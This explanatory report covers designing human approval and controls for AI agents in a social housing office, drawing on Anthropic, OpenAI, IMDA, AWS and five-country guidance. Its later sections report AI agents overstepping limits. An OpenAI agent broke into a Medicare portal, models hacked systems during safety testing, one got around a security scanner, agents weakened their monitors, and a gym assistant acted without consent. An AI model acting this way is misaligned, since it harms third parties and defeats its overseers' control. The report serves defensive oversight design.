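Classifying systems by purpose directs attention to the people they may harm. Applicants for social housing often depend on the result and have little power to challenge it, whether a person or a program enters the final decision. Purpose is also harder to disguise than autonomy. A supplier can quickly add an "approve" button so that a person appears to make the decision, but the system still assesses who gets a home.

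The weakness of classifying systems by purpose is that a system's purpose says little about how its errors take effect. An unattended agent that books repairs could act on every letter it misread before anyone noticed. Yet it probably falls outside Annex III of the EU AI Act, so the Act's high-risk rules would not require anyone to supervise it.

The tenancy that ends by mistake is a more serious test. Annex III covers systems that revoke essential public services, and an authority could argue that an agent does this when it ends a social tenancy. The provider could reply that the agent only records the tenant's own choice. The draft gives this reply some support, because it exempts software that only tells a manager that a fixed-term employment contract is about to expire. But an agent that interprets an ambiguous letter and then acts on it does much more than send a reminder. It is probably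 high-risk, though the draft does not settle the point. An assessment of autonomy and agency would make the danger obvious, because the agent can, without anyone's approval, make a change that is hard to reverse.

Ranking systems by autonomy would put a tool that summarises eligibility applications for a caseworker in the same low tier as one that summarises complaints about bins. But a misleading sentence in an eligibility summary could influence the caseworker, and the rejected applicant may never learn of it. Adding an approval step would not help much, because the caseworker already makes the decision.

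Under the Act, a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and Article 14 then requires human oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The housing office can follow the same order for all its tools, including those outside the Act. It should first consider what a tenant or applicant could lose, then decide how good the evidence for the system must be. Next, it should use what the system can do alone to decide where people must be able to stop it. For example, a caseworker must still read the application behind an eligibility summary, and a repair agent needs limits on what it can book and a way to cancel bookings.

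## How to make human approval work when a system can act

With the drafter, nothing leaves the office until a caseworker sends the letter herself. The approved sender sends the letter as soon as she clicks to approve it. If the same click also changes the tenancy record, other staff and programs may act on the new entry within minutes. The review before that click is the caseworker's last chance to notice that the tenant only said she might have to leave in June.

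### Checkpoints, escalation and write staging

A *checkpoint* is an approval step at a fixed point in the work, which applies however good the system's output looks. The person can approve, reject or correct the action. Safin and Balta recommend checkpoints for steps that designers know in advance will need review, such as ending a tenancy. An auditor can also see from the design exactly where people check the work. But a checkpoint before every letter interrupts the caseworker for each harmless acknowledgement as well as each letter that leads to someone losing their home, and most of the letters she sees will be harmless.

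With *escalation*, the system stops and refers a case to a person. It may do this when its confidence is below a set threshold, a letter contradicts the tenant's file, or a request is outside its remit. This suits work where most cases are easy and nobody can list the hard ones beforehand. Safin and Balta warn that users lose trust in a system that escalates too often or too vaguely. Confident mistakes are more dangerous. If the system wrongly concludes, with high confidence, that the tenant has given notice, no confidence threshold will stop the letter, so an office should not rely on escalation alone for its most serious actions.

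*Write staging* holds a change as a draft until someone commits it to the official record. The June end date would wait as a pending entry, the flat would stay off the list of vacant homes, and staff could discard the entry if it was wrong. If the database does not support pending entries, the office must build a separate holding area and accept some delay. Staging fails if staff commit whole batches without checking them, or if another program treats pending entries as final. It also cannot help once a letter has reached the tenant.

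Safin and Balta describe a public body whose system emails incoming documents to the responsible department. Its designers considered a checkpoint where an expert would confirm every email. As the system became more accurate, they judged that misdirected items were too rare to justify this, and escalated only low-confidence items instead. They also decided against staging, because the department's staff could correct a mistake. Safin and Balta do not give the error rate or the confidence threshold, so other organisations cannot tell whether the same change would be safe for them. The housing office should be more cautious, because its letters go to tenants, who may not know that a letter is wrong.

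### What the approver needs to see

A caseworker learns almost nothing from a request that reads "Process letter 418?" The table uses invented details to show a more useful request for the false notice.

| Part of the request | What it shows | What it helps her notice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Send the attached letter accepting notice, and end the tenancy on 30 June | One click has two effects |
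| Target | The tenant's name, address and tenancy number | The system has picked the wrong tenant |
| Evidence | The tenant's own sentence about June, with a link to the letter | She wrote "may" |
| What staff cannot undo | The tenant may act on the letter, and the office can offer the flat to others from tomorrow | This request deserves more time than most |
| Ways to refuse | Reject, edit, or phone the tenant first | Approval is not the only way to clear the screen |

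The action and target should come from the function call that the software is about to run, because the model's own description of it may be wrong. Anthropic took a similar precaution with the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer does not see the agent's messages, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. An approval should also cover only the version the caseworker saw. If the letter or the date changes afterwards, the system should ask for approval again.

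The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, similarly recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, with useful extra information such as the action's risk or a confidence score. The confidence score is questionable because a figure of 97% beside the false notice would give the caseworker a reason to stop reading. In the fact-checking experiments, persuasive displays did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

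Approvers also need the knowledge to judge what they see. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that users of Cowork, the company's product for general office work, should not have to evaluate technical commands. Anthropic therefore relied on fixed limits on what the system could reach. A caseworker can judge a letter about a tenancy but probably not a database command, so the office should restrict which commands the system can run instead of asking her to approve them.

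An approver can realistically refuse only if refusing is no harder for her than approving. If she has to write a new letter from scratch every time she rejects one, and her manager counts how many she clears, she will learn to approve. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before someone approves or rejects. It would be better to require a justification only for approval, so that refusing stays easy. If no approver is available, IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default.

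### Approving a plan is not approving each action

Some systems present a plan before they start, such as "answer this morning's repair letters, book the visits and update the records". The caseworker can object to the approach, but she cannot see from the plan which tenants will get which replies, because the system may not have opened their letters yet. She is agreeing to a method, so some of the actions that follow may surprise her.

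In an example from Anthropic, a user asked a programming agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent found branches on a shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through, it found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but had mistaken something the user said earlier for consent to that particular action.

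Claude Code's current rules are stricter. According to Anthropic, to lift a block, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once. By that standard, telling the housing office's system to "deal with the June letters" would not authorise it to end a tenancy.

People seem to look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This does not show that they are better at finding dangers in plans, since a programmer may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design.

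Products differ in what happens after approval. In Claude Code, the first option on the approval screen normally accepts the plan and lets the agent continue under automated review, while another lets the user check each edit. In the manual mode of Anthropic's browser agent, the user approves a list of websites and an approach. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says the agent must still ask before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The browser agent's design suits the housing office better, because a caseworker could approve the approach once and still see each letter that ends a tenancy.

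### Do people keep paying attention?

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. In August 2026 it put the approval rate at 97%. The increase does not prove that users became less careful, because the product and its users had also changed.

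Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

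The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it did not, some of the decline may reflect differences between the testers who saw one early and those who saw one late.

The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. Still, the failure rate is so high that the problem probably remains despite these objections. A caseworker knows more about tenancies than a hired tester knows about an unfamiliar program, but she may see far more than 50 requests a day.

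Many users avoid approval requests altogether. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. OpenAI saw similar behaviour among users of its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent requests can reduce security by pushing people towards such settings.

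A sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach removes many of the approval requests. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in October 2025, in *Beyond permission prompts*. It lets the agent edit the project's files without asking but blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that this cut permission requests by 84%. The figure does not measure safety, and Anthropic does not report whether people examined the remaining requests more carefully.

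Experienced users of Claude Code let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a sensible way to supervise an hour-long programming task, but it would not help the housing office much, because a caseworker cannot stop a letter that has already been sent.

### What an acceptance rate does not reveal

An acceptance rate of 97% could be correct, rather than a sign of carelessness, if 97% of the requests were fine. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed letters are wrong. A caseworker who reads them all and rejects exactly those 20 has an acceptance rate of 98%. A caseworker who reads nothing and rejects 20 at random has the same rate, but will catch, on average, fewer than one of the wrong letters.

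To tell these caseworkers apart, the office needs to know which requests were wrong. The acceptance rate does not show this, or how much harm the wrongly approved letters did. It also leaves out every action the system took without a request. An office could therefore improve its rate by writing broader permission rules, without anyone getting better at checking.

### A thousand quick checks or fifty careful ones

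Suppose the housing office's system takes 1,000 actions a day. Staff can undo 950 of them, such as provisional notes and repair bookings. The other 50 are letters about rent or the end of a tenancy, which staff cannot take back. Approving all 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes 8.3 hours. Reviewing only the 50 letters at five minutes each takes about 4.2 hours, so staff spend about half as much time in total but ten times as long on each decision.

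The earlier cost example, in which 20 uncaught errors a day cost £5,550, gives a rough idea of the difference in harm. We assume that the false notice and the four wrong answers about rent are all among the 50 letters, and that each reviewer is equally likely to catch any error she checks for.

| Illustrative arrangement | Staff time | Share of checked errors caught | Expected daily cost of errors |
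|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval of all 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | About £4,800 |
| Careful review of 50 | 4.2 hours | 80%, assumed | £1,230 |

The 80% is a guess, and nobody has measured how much the extra time would help caseworkers. The careful review would still do less harm overall even if it caught only slightly more errors than the quick one. Quick approval of everything would do less harm than the careful review only if it caught more than about 78% of errors.

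This arrangement depends on the system stopping for the right 50 actions. The office should attach the checkpoint to the function that ends a tenancy, not to the model's judgement of what a letter is about. If the model then misreads the tenant's letter as notice, it still cannot end her tenancy without reaching the checkpoint. A genuine notice that the model misfiles as a repair request would still go unreviewed.

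The other 950 actions need safeguards that don't depend on someone approving each one. *Limits inside the tools*, which Safin and Balta call "tool fencing", are the most dependable. Each tool checks requests and rejects any outside its permitted range. The booking tool could refuse repairs above £200 or a second visit to the same home on the same day. *Staging* could hold bookings until the next morning, giving staff time to cancel them. *Escalation* would pass unclear letters to a caseworker, and checking a random sample of the rest would show how often the system handled them wrongly.

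The office could also add an *automated reviewer*, a second AI system that checks an action before it runs. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

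Automated reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of the cases in a synthetic test where an agent went beyond what its user wanted, such as by deleting data. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and that it isn't shown what an agent does within the sandbox. Such a reviewer would be a useful extra check on the 950 actions, but a poor replacement for the caseworker on the 50.

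Even reversible actions can become a serious problem in large numbers. One wrong repair booking takes a minute to cancel, but 950 would take almost 16 hours, and tenants would already have stayed at home to wait for a plumber. The office therefore needs a daily cap on each type of action, even those that are easy to undo individually.

### What current products allow by default

AI companies differ on who should approve an agent's actions. The table compares two coding agents in their standard modes with Anthropic's browser agent in its automatic mode.

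| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, "Ask for approval" | Claude in Chrome, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without asking | Edits in the project folder, and other actions that pass an automated review | Edits and routine commands in the project folder | Actions that pass an automated review |
| Needs a person's approval | Actions the user has marked "ask", and further actions after repeated blocks | Internet access, edits outside the folder, destructive actions in connected apps | Entering sensitive information, granting authorisations, changing permissions |
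| Blocked by default | Mass deletion of cloud storage, or sending sensitive data outside | Changes to protected folders, such as the project's version history | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions |

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. By late November it was the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan, although organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-data law still start in manual mode. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. A sufficiently specific approval can lift some blocks.

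OpenAI was more cautious about defaults. In September, it still recommended starting with "Ask for approval" and required users of its desktop app to switch on automated review themselves. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox sets what Codex can do, and the approval rules determine when it must ask to go further.

Anthropic's evidence for its change includes real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence that an automated reviewer can outperform tired people on clearly dangerous commands. It does not show that an automated reviewer could tell whether a tenant has given notice,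 which depends on a sentence in a letter.

Both coding agents can edit project files freely partly because programmers can restore earlier versions. A letter can't be taken back once it is sent, so products that send messages are a better comparison for the housing office, and several are stricter. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent aims to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending communications, modifying data and submitting forms, and that the user may have to complete payments personally. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This is safer for a single letter, but at 1,000 letters a day it would again produce too many approval requests.

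OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes several settings between these extremes. Users can require approval for everything, let ChatGPT read without asking, or also let it take low-risk actions. In some apps, they can allow all actions. OpenAI says that actions such as sending emails and editing records may need more review. Even in its guide to the browser agent's automatic mode, Anthropic tells users to stay close or consider manual approval when a task involves money or messages sent in their name. The office should follow that advice for its 50 letters instead of copying a coding agent's default.

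### Singapore's framework

IMDA first published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes decisions, such as changes to sensitive data or final decisions in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and sending communications
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
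- limits set by the user, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

The third is the most useful addition for the housing office. A system that normally opens one tenant's file for each letter should stop if it tries to open 30, even though it has permission to read them all. The second is harder to apply. Read literally, it covers every letter the office sends, including acknowledgements, which could bring back hundreds of approvals a day. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. The office could send acknowledgements in fixed wording that the model cannot change, and keep caseworkers' time for letters with consequences.

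Two of the framework's case studies show how companies have chosen their checkpoints. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files freely but by default asks permission before editing them, and that permission lasts for one session. It explains complex commands in plain language, and it can ask again about a command the user has already allowed if a later version looks suspicious. X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and trains them to expect errors about candidates with unusual careers. Neither case study gives figures on how many mistakes the approvers catch.

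The framework is more specific than most about checking whether oversight still works. It recommends tracking the *override rate*, or how often people reject or change an action, because a low rate may mean they approve everything. It also recommends measuring *response times*, since very fast answers may indicate fatigue, and looking for *outlier reviewers* whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'.

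Each measure can mislead. A low override rate, like a high acceptance rate, may mean only that the system is usually right. A slow response may mean only that the caseworker was away from her desk. A very fast one is more informative, because nobody can read a two-page letter in four seconds. A caseworker who rejects five times as many letters as her colleagues may be the only one reading them, so a manager should look at her decisions before telling her to speed up.

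The office can test oversight more directly by adding a few requests it knows to be wrong, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. The software must prevent these requests from taking effect if approved, and staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. Suppose caseworkers catch 14 of 20 planted errors in a month. Their estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%, so the office should combine several months of results before comparing individuals. If the rate is still low, another reminder to be careful is unlikely to help much. The office should send caseworkers fewer requests, make the evidence easier to check, or remove the system's permission to take the action.

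## Which controls a system needs when it acts unattended

The unattended agent sends letters and changes records without a caseworker's approval, so the office needs other ways to limit the damage from its mistakes. Its permissions need to tighten mainly with its agency, meaning how much it can change. Monitoring depends mainly on its autonomy, because the longer it works without anyone looking, the sooner something else must detect a fault and stop it. Every version of the tool, including the summariser, needs a few basic controls, such as a named owner and a log.

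These controls apply to more systems than the name "unattended agent" suggests. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, written for public bodies and regulated companies, puts a system in scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific change. That includes the arrangement in which caseworkers review 50 serious letters a day while the system carries out 950 other actions by itself. Reading the letters carefully will not reveal a fault in the 950 bookings and notes.

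AWS argues that as a system becomes more autonomous, people spend less time approving its actions but much more time auditing it and maintaining its controls. An office that stops spending four hours a day on approvals should expect to spend some of that time reading logs, testing limits and responding to alarms.

### The controls for each version of the tool

The table starts from the six security dimensions that AWS applies to its scopes, shown in brackets. It adds controls from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued this guidance on 1 May 2026. The entries for the housing tool are judgements, because neither source discusses a similar tool.

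| Control | Summariser | Drafter | Approved sender | Unattended agent | Scales with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On every version** | | | | | |
| Named owner | One manager | One manager | One manager | One manager, and someone on duty whenever it runs | Neither, though duty cover grows with autonomy |
| Isolation (agent and model controls) | Approved network destinations only | Same | Same | Same | Neither |
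| **Stricter as the system does more** | | | | | |
| Identity (identity context) | Own account, and the caseworker's login | Same | Also proof of who approved each letter | Own identity, checked at every request | Both |
| Permissions (agency perimeters) | Read one letter and one file | Same | Write access that an approval unlocks | Write access for one task, which then expires | Agency |
| Memory (data, memory and state) | None | None | Notes it can read but not edit | Notes that expire, kept apart for each tenant and checked for tampering | Both |
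| Logs (audit and logging) | Letter, summary and user | Also the draft | Also each approval or refusal | Also every action and what led to it | Both |
| **Only with the power to act** | | | | | |
| Tool fencing (agency perimeters) | None | None | Permitted letters and fields | Same, with narrower limits | Agency |
| Caps on volume and spending | None | None | Daily | Hourly and daily | Both |
| Staging and rollback (orchestration) | None | None | Pending record changes | Same, and a tested way to reverse a batch | Agency |
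| Live monitoring (agent and model controls) | None | None | Daily check of approvals | Alarms within minutes | Autonomy |
| Automatic stop (agent and model controls) | None | None | No action without an approver | Loss of access to mail and records | Both |

The drafter needs almost no technical controls beyond the summariser's, because it can't change anything either. None of these controls reduces automation bias.

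A read-only system that starts itself is an exception to the last group. If the office ran the summariser overnight, a fault could make it summarise the same letter thousands of times and run up a large bill with the model provider. It would need a spending cap and an alarm even though it couldn't act.

### Identity, permissions and limits

Like the summariser, the unattended agent needs a *separate identity*, which it should not share with other agents. The five countries' agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. With separate identities, if the housing office has one agent for repairs and another for rent, it can block the rent agent without interrupting repairs. This control matters more as autonomy increases because, when a scanned letter starts the run, there is no caseworker's login to trace an action back to. It also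 matters more as agency increases, since a stolen key does more damage if it can be used to end tenancies.

*Short-lived permissions* expire when a job is finished. When a letter about a leak arrives, the office's own software could give the agent a key that lets it read that tenant's file and book one repair within the next ten minutes. Anyone who stole the key that evening could do nothing with it. The agent could still misuse the key during those ten minutes, so the office also needs a fixed limit on the agent's permissions. AWS calls this a "permissions boundary", a maximum that no later setting can exceed. With a boundary that excludes ending tenancies, the repairs agent still could not end one if a technician mistakenly gave it a copy of an administrator's permissions. Both measures become more necessary as a system does more on its own.

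Safin and Balta describe two forms of *tool fencing*, which places limits inside the tools. One restricts what a tool can reach, for example by letting the booking tool work only for homes the office manages. The other restricts the values a tool will accept. For example, a record-editing tool could reject any request that fills in the "tenancy end date" field, which the office reserves for caseworkers. Fencing scales with agency, but it cannot detect when a permitted letter is going to the wrong tenant.

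*Caps* limit the combined effect of permitted actions. The £200 limit on each repair would still let the agent spend £190,000 by booking 950 repairs, so the office needs a daily limit on total spending as well. The right cap depends on agency, which determines how much harm each action can do, and on autonomy, which determines how many actions can happen before anyone checks them.

The sources differ on whether a system may change its own limits. AWS lists "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation" among the controls for its highest scope, but also says that such an agent must never operate outside its designed purpose. The five-country agencies would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Their rule is safer, because an agent told to clear a backlog could do so by raising its own limits. Only a person should raise a limit, though software outside the agent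 could reasonably lower one after an alarm.

### Logs, monitoring and ways to stop

A *log* needs to record what the agent did and what led to it. AWS divides this into two layers: one lists each request to another system, with the time, the account and the details, and the other holds the prompt, the model's written reasoning and the alternatives it considered. For the false notice to leave, the first layer would show that the agent ended a tenancy at 10:14. The second would show the tenant's sentence with "may" in it and the model's conclusion that she had given notice. The letter and the records the agent retrieved are more dependable than the model's written reasoning, which does not always accurately describe how it reached an answer.

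The more agency and autonomy a system has, the more of its activity is worth recording, but more logging is not always better. The five-country agencies warn that agents' logs can be long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes important entries hard to find. The housing office could keep the full record for a limited period and give staff a short daily list of record changes, refusals and unusual cases.

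AI agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them, so an unattended agent should not have permission to edit its logs or alarm settings. The mail system and the tenancy database can write the log instead, so that staff have an independent record to compare with the agent's own report of its work.

*Live monitoring* compares what the agent is doing with what it normally does. Simple counts, such as letters sent per hour or files opened per letter, would catch many faults without a second AI model. They are less useful when each step looks normal by itself. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI redesigned its safeguards after a model took steps to get around a security scanner. The new monitor follows the direction of a whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be bypassing an instruction or a safety limit. A system needs more monitoring as it becomes more autonomous,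 because monitoring does part of the job of the person who would otherwise be watching.

*Rollback* returns records to an earlier state, and the need for it grows with a system's agency. If the tenancy database keeps the old value whenever the agent changes one, staff can restore 300 end dates in a single step. However, restoring the whole batch would also erase any corrections a caseworker has made in the meantime. For a letter, the best the office can do is what AWS calls compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a phone call and a letter withdrawing the notice.

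An *automatic stop* cuts off the agent when a measurement passes a set limit. It should withdraw the agent's access to the mail system and the database, because a model may not follow an instruction to stop. AWS also suggests "graceful degradation", in which a system drops to a lower level of autonomy while staff investigate. At the housing office, the unattended agent could become the approved sender for the afternoon, but only if caseworkers have time to approve the letters that pile up. The need for a stop grows with autonomy, because nobody is present to stop the agent manually, and with agency, because the agent does more harm in each extra minute it runs.

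A *named owner* decides what the agent may do and answers for the result. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* tells organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for risks from their own use of AI. That executive is unlikely to answer an alarm at night, so the housing office also needs someone on duty who knows how to switch the agent off and can do so without asking permission. If no such person is available at night, the agent should leave any action that is hard to undo until the morning.

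### A fault that sends 200 wrong notices an hour

The speed of these controls affects how much harm a failure does. Suppose the housing office has 10,000 tenants and lets the agent send rent arrears notices, normally about 30 a day, to tenants who are 14 days behind. After an update, the agent misreads the rule and starts writing to tenants whose rent is due within 14 days, sending 200 notices an hour, day and night. Each wrong notice costs £100 in corrections and distress, the same figure used earlier for a wrong answer about rent.

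| Safeguard | How long the fault runs | Wrong notices | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily review | Up to 24 hours | 4,800 | £480,000 |
| Cap of 50 notices a day | 15 minutes | 50 | £5,000 |
| Alert that stops the agent | 10 minutes | 33 | £3,300 |

The first row shows the worst case, in which the fault begins just after a review. If it began at a random time, it would on average run for 12 hours and produce 2,400 wrong notices. The table treats every notice sent during the fault as wrong.

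The alert does slightly better than the cap here, but it is less dependable because it works only if it detects that something is unusual, while the cap works whatever caused the fault. If the alert misses one such fault in five, the expected number of wrong notices is about 990 with only a daily review as backup, and below 40 with the cap as well. An office that can add only one of the two should therefore choose the cap, which is also easier to build.

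If the office set the cap at 50 notices an hour instead of 50 a day, the agent could send 1,200 wrong notices between reviews. If a daily cap reset at midnight, the agent would send another 50 the next morning. Reaching the cap should therefore stop the agent until a person has found the cause and restarted it.

Holding each notice in an outgoing queue for an hour would work better than either safeguard. If the alert stopped the agent after 10 minutes, staff could delete all 33 notices before any tenant saw one. An hour's delay is acceptable for rent notices but not for a reply about a gas leak.

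None of these fast controls would catch a small, steady fault. If the agent added 10 wrong notices a day to the usual 30, it would stay below the cap and probably would not trigger the alert. Somebody would have to read a sample of the notices to find the mistake, so the office still needs its slower reviews.

### What the five-country guidance recommends

The May 2026 guidance sorts the risks of AI agents into five categories. The table gives one of its hypothetical examples for each, with a relevant control from elsewhere in the guidance.

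| Risk | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access, so an attacker who takes over a minor tool can approve payments | Minimum access, with temporary credentials for powerful actions |
| Design and configuration | A customer-service agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up | A fresh check at every request |
| Behaviour | An agent that must keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts | Explicit prohibitions, and tests that look for such shortcuts |
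| Structural | One agent invents a fact, and the agents that receive it accept it as true | Separation between agents, and checks at each handover |
| Accountability | Several agents make a payment together, and nobody can tell which one caused an error | A single log across agents, and clear responsibility for errors |

The housing office's chain of summariser and reply agent is an example of the structural risk.

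The agencies also recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. They say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary, and that an agent should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They advise organisations to build these controls into their existing security work rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline, since an agent is also ordinary software with accounts, networks and suppliers.

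The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would exclude most of the housing office's letters, because even a routine request for a plumber may mention an illness or a violent former partner. The agencies don't say how much risk or sensitivity is too much. They also recommend approval steps for agents that reset systems or delete critical records, which are hardly low-risk tasks.

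The advice makes more sense as a starting position than as a permanent ban. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies expect agents to behave unexpectedly, and they put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. An office that gives an agent sensitive work should therefore be able to explain which controls make that acceptable.

The guidance uses hypothetical examples and gives no figures on how often each kind of failure happens. It also lists dozens of practices without ranking them by cost or effect. A small housing office cannot do everything on the list, which includes cryptographic attestation, a method of proving that an agent is running unmodified code. The office would get more from separate accounts, permission checks at every request, caps and a reliable way to stop the system.

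The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, or dropping a low-value process. The housing office could straight away use an ordinary mail-merge program to acknowledge 1,000 letters a day, and no hidden instruction in a tenant's letter could change what the program sends.

### Three incidents from 2026

Agents have already taken steps that were clearly against the user's intention. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the research organisation METR, listed 44 such cases by June 2026, and 25 of them combined overreach with some form of deception. The catalogue cannot show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

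In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

The clearest missing control on the user's side was an approval step before any action that affected somebody else. The notice omits how the assistant made the changes, but the gym's system should have blocked one customer's assistant from removing another customer. A cap or a rate alarm would not have helped, because a single action did the harm. The housing office's agent could fail in the same way if it moved one tenant up the repairs list by cancelling another tenant's visit. The booking tool should therefore reject any change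 to a different tenant's booking.

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

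The agent only had to find information, but nothing confined it to reading. A network control that limited it to approved sites, or to stored copies of them, would have prevented the breach. Live monitoring was also missing. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected the breach on 11 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing the past activity of models in training. The portal's operators had not noticed it either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese promising to examine why.

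OpenAI then waited another 30 days before it emailed the agency responsible, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent. These delays could have been much shorter if each side had a named person responsible, with a direct way to reach the other. The housing office should give its suppliers the phone number of whoever is on duty and know whom to call at each supplier.

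OpenAI has since added live monitoring during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that this let the company report another improper access, to a New South Wales government system, within 48 hours, compared with almost 12 weeks previously. But an alarm only limits how long a breach lasts, and the agent still got in. A network restriction can prevent such access.

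The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is tightening its controls after models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked real systems during safety testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute is restricting when agents in its cyber tests can reach the internet and introducing live monitoring that should detect and block a malicious agent. These agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often an office product would attack anything. But the testers knew they were handling dangerous capabilities and still needed stronger network limits, so a housing office should not assume that its agent will stay within its limits because the work is routine.

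### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think that no set of controls is enough. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. As Safin and Balta summarise the case, risks to people rise with every increase in autonomy, and semi-autonomous systems with meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

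With the approved-sender version of the housing tool, a caseworker already has the research, drafting and posting done for her. Switching to the unattended agent saves only her review time, and it removes the last chance to notice that a tenant wrote "may". If the earlier steps provide most of the benefit and this last one adds much of the danger, the office should keep the approved sender.

People affected by a decision may also care whether a person took part in it. Safin and Balta cite a 2025 study by Diebel and colleagues, which found that people consider decisions delegated entirely to AI less fair than those that still involve a person, and that this erodes trust in the official responsible. A tenant who loses her home might therefore have a reasonable complaint even if the agent made fewer mistakes than caseworkers do.

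Human reviewers are often slow or inattentive, so autonomous agents should be compared with them rather than with an ideal reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, an automated reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. AWS argues that when approvals become reflexive, the organisation has shifted the blame to people "who have been placed in a position to fail". An agent that can do only a few limited things may be safer than a powerful one that a tired person is supposed to supervise.

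Delay can also cause harm. Suppose tenants report 10 leaks by email one night, and one is a false alarm. If the agent can send a plumber for up to £200 a visit, it wastes at most £200 on the false alarm. If all 10 reports wait until morning and each real leak does another £500 of damage, the delay costs £4,500. A caseworker on a night shift might do better than the agent, but many offices could not afford one.

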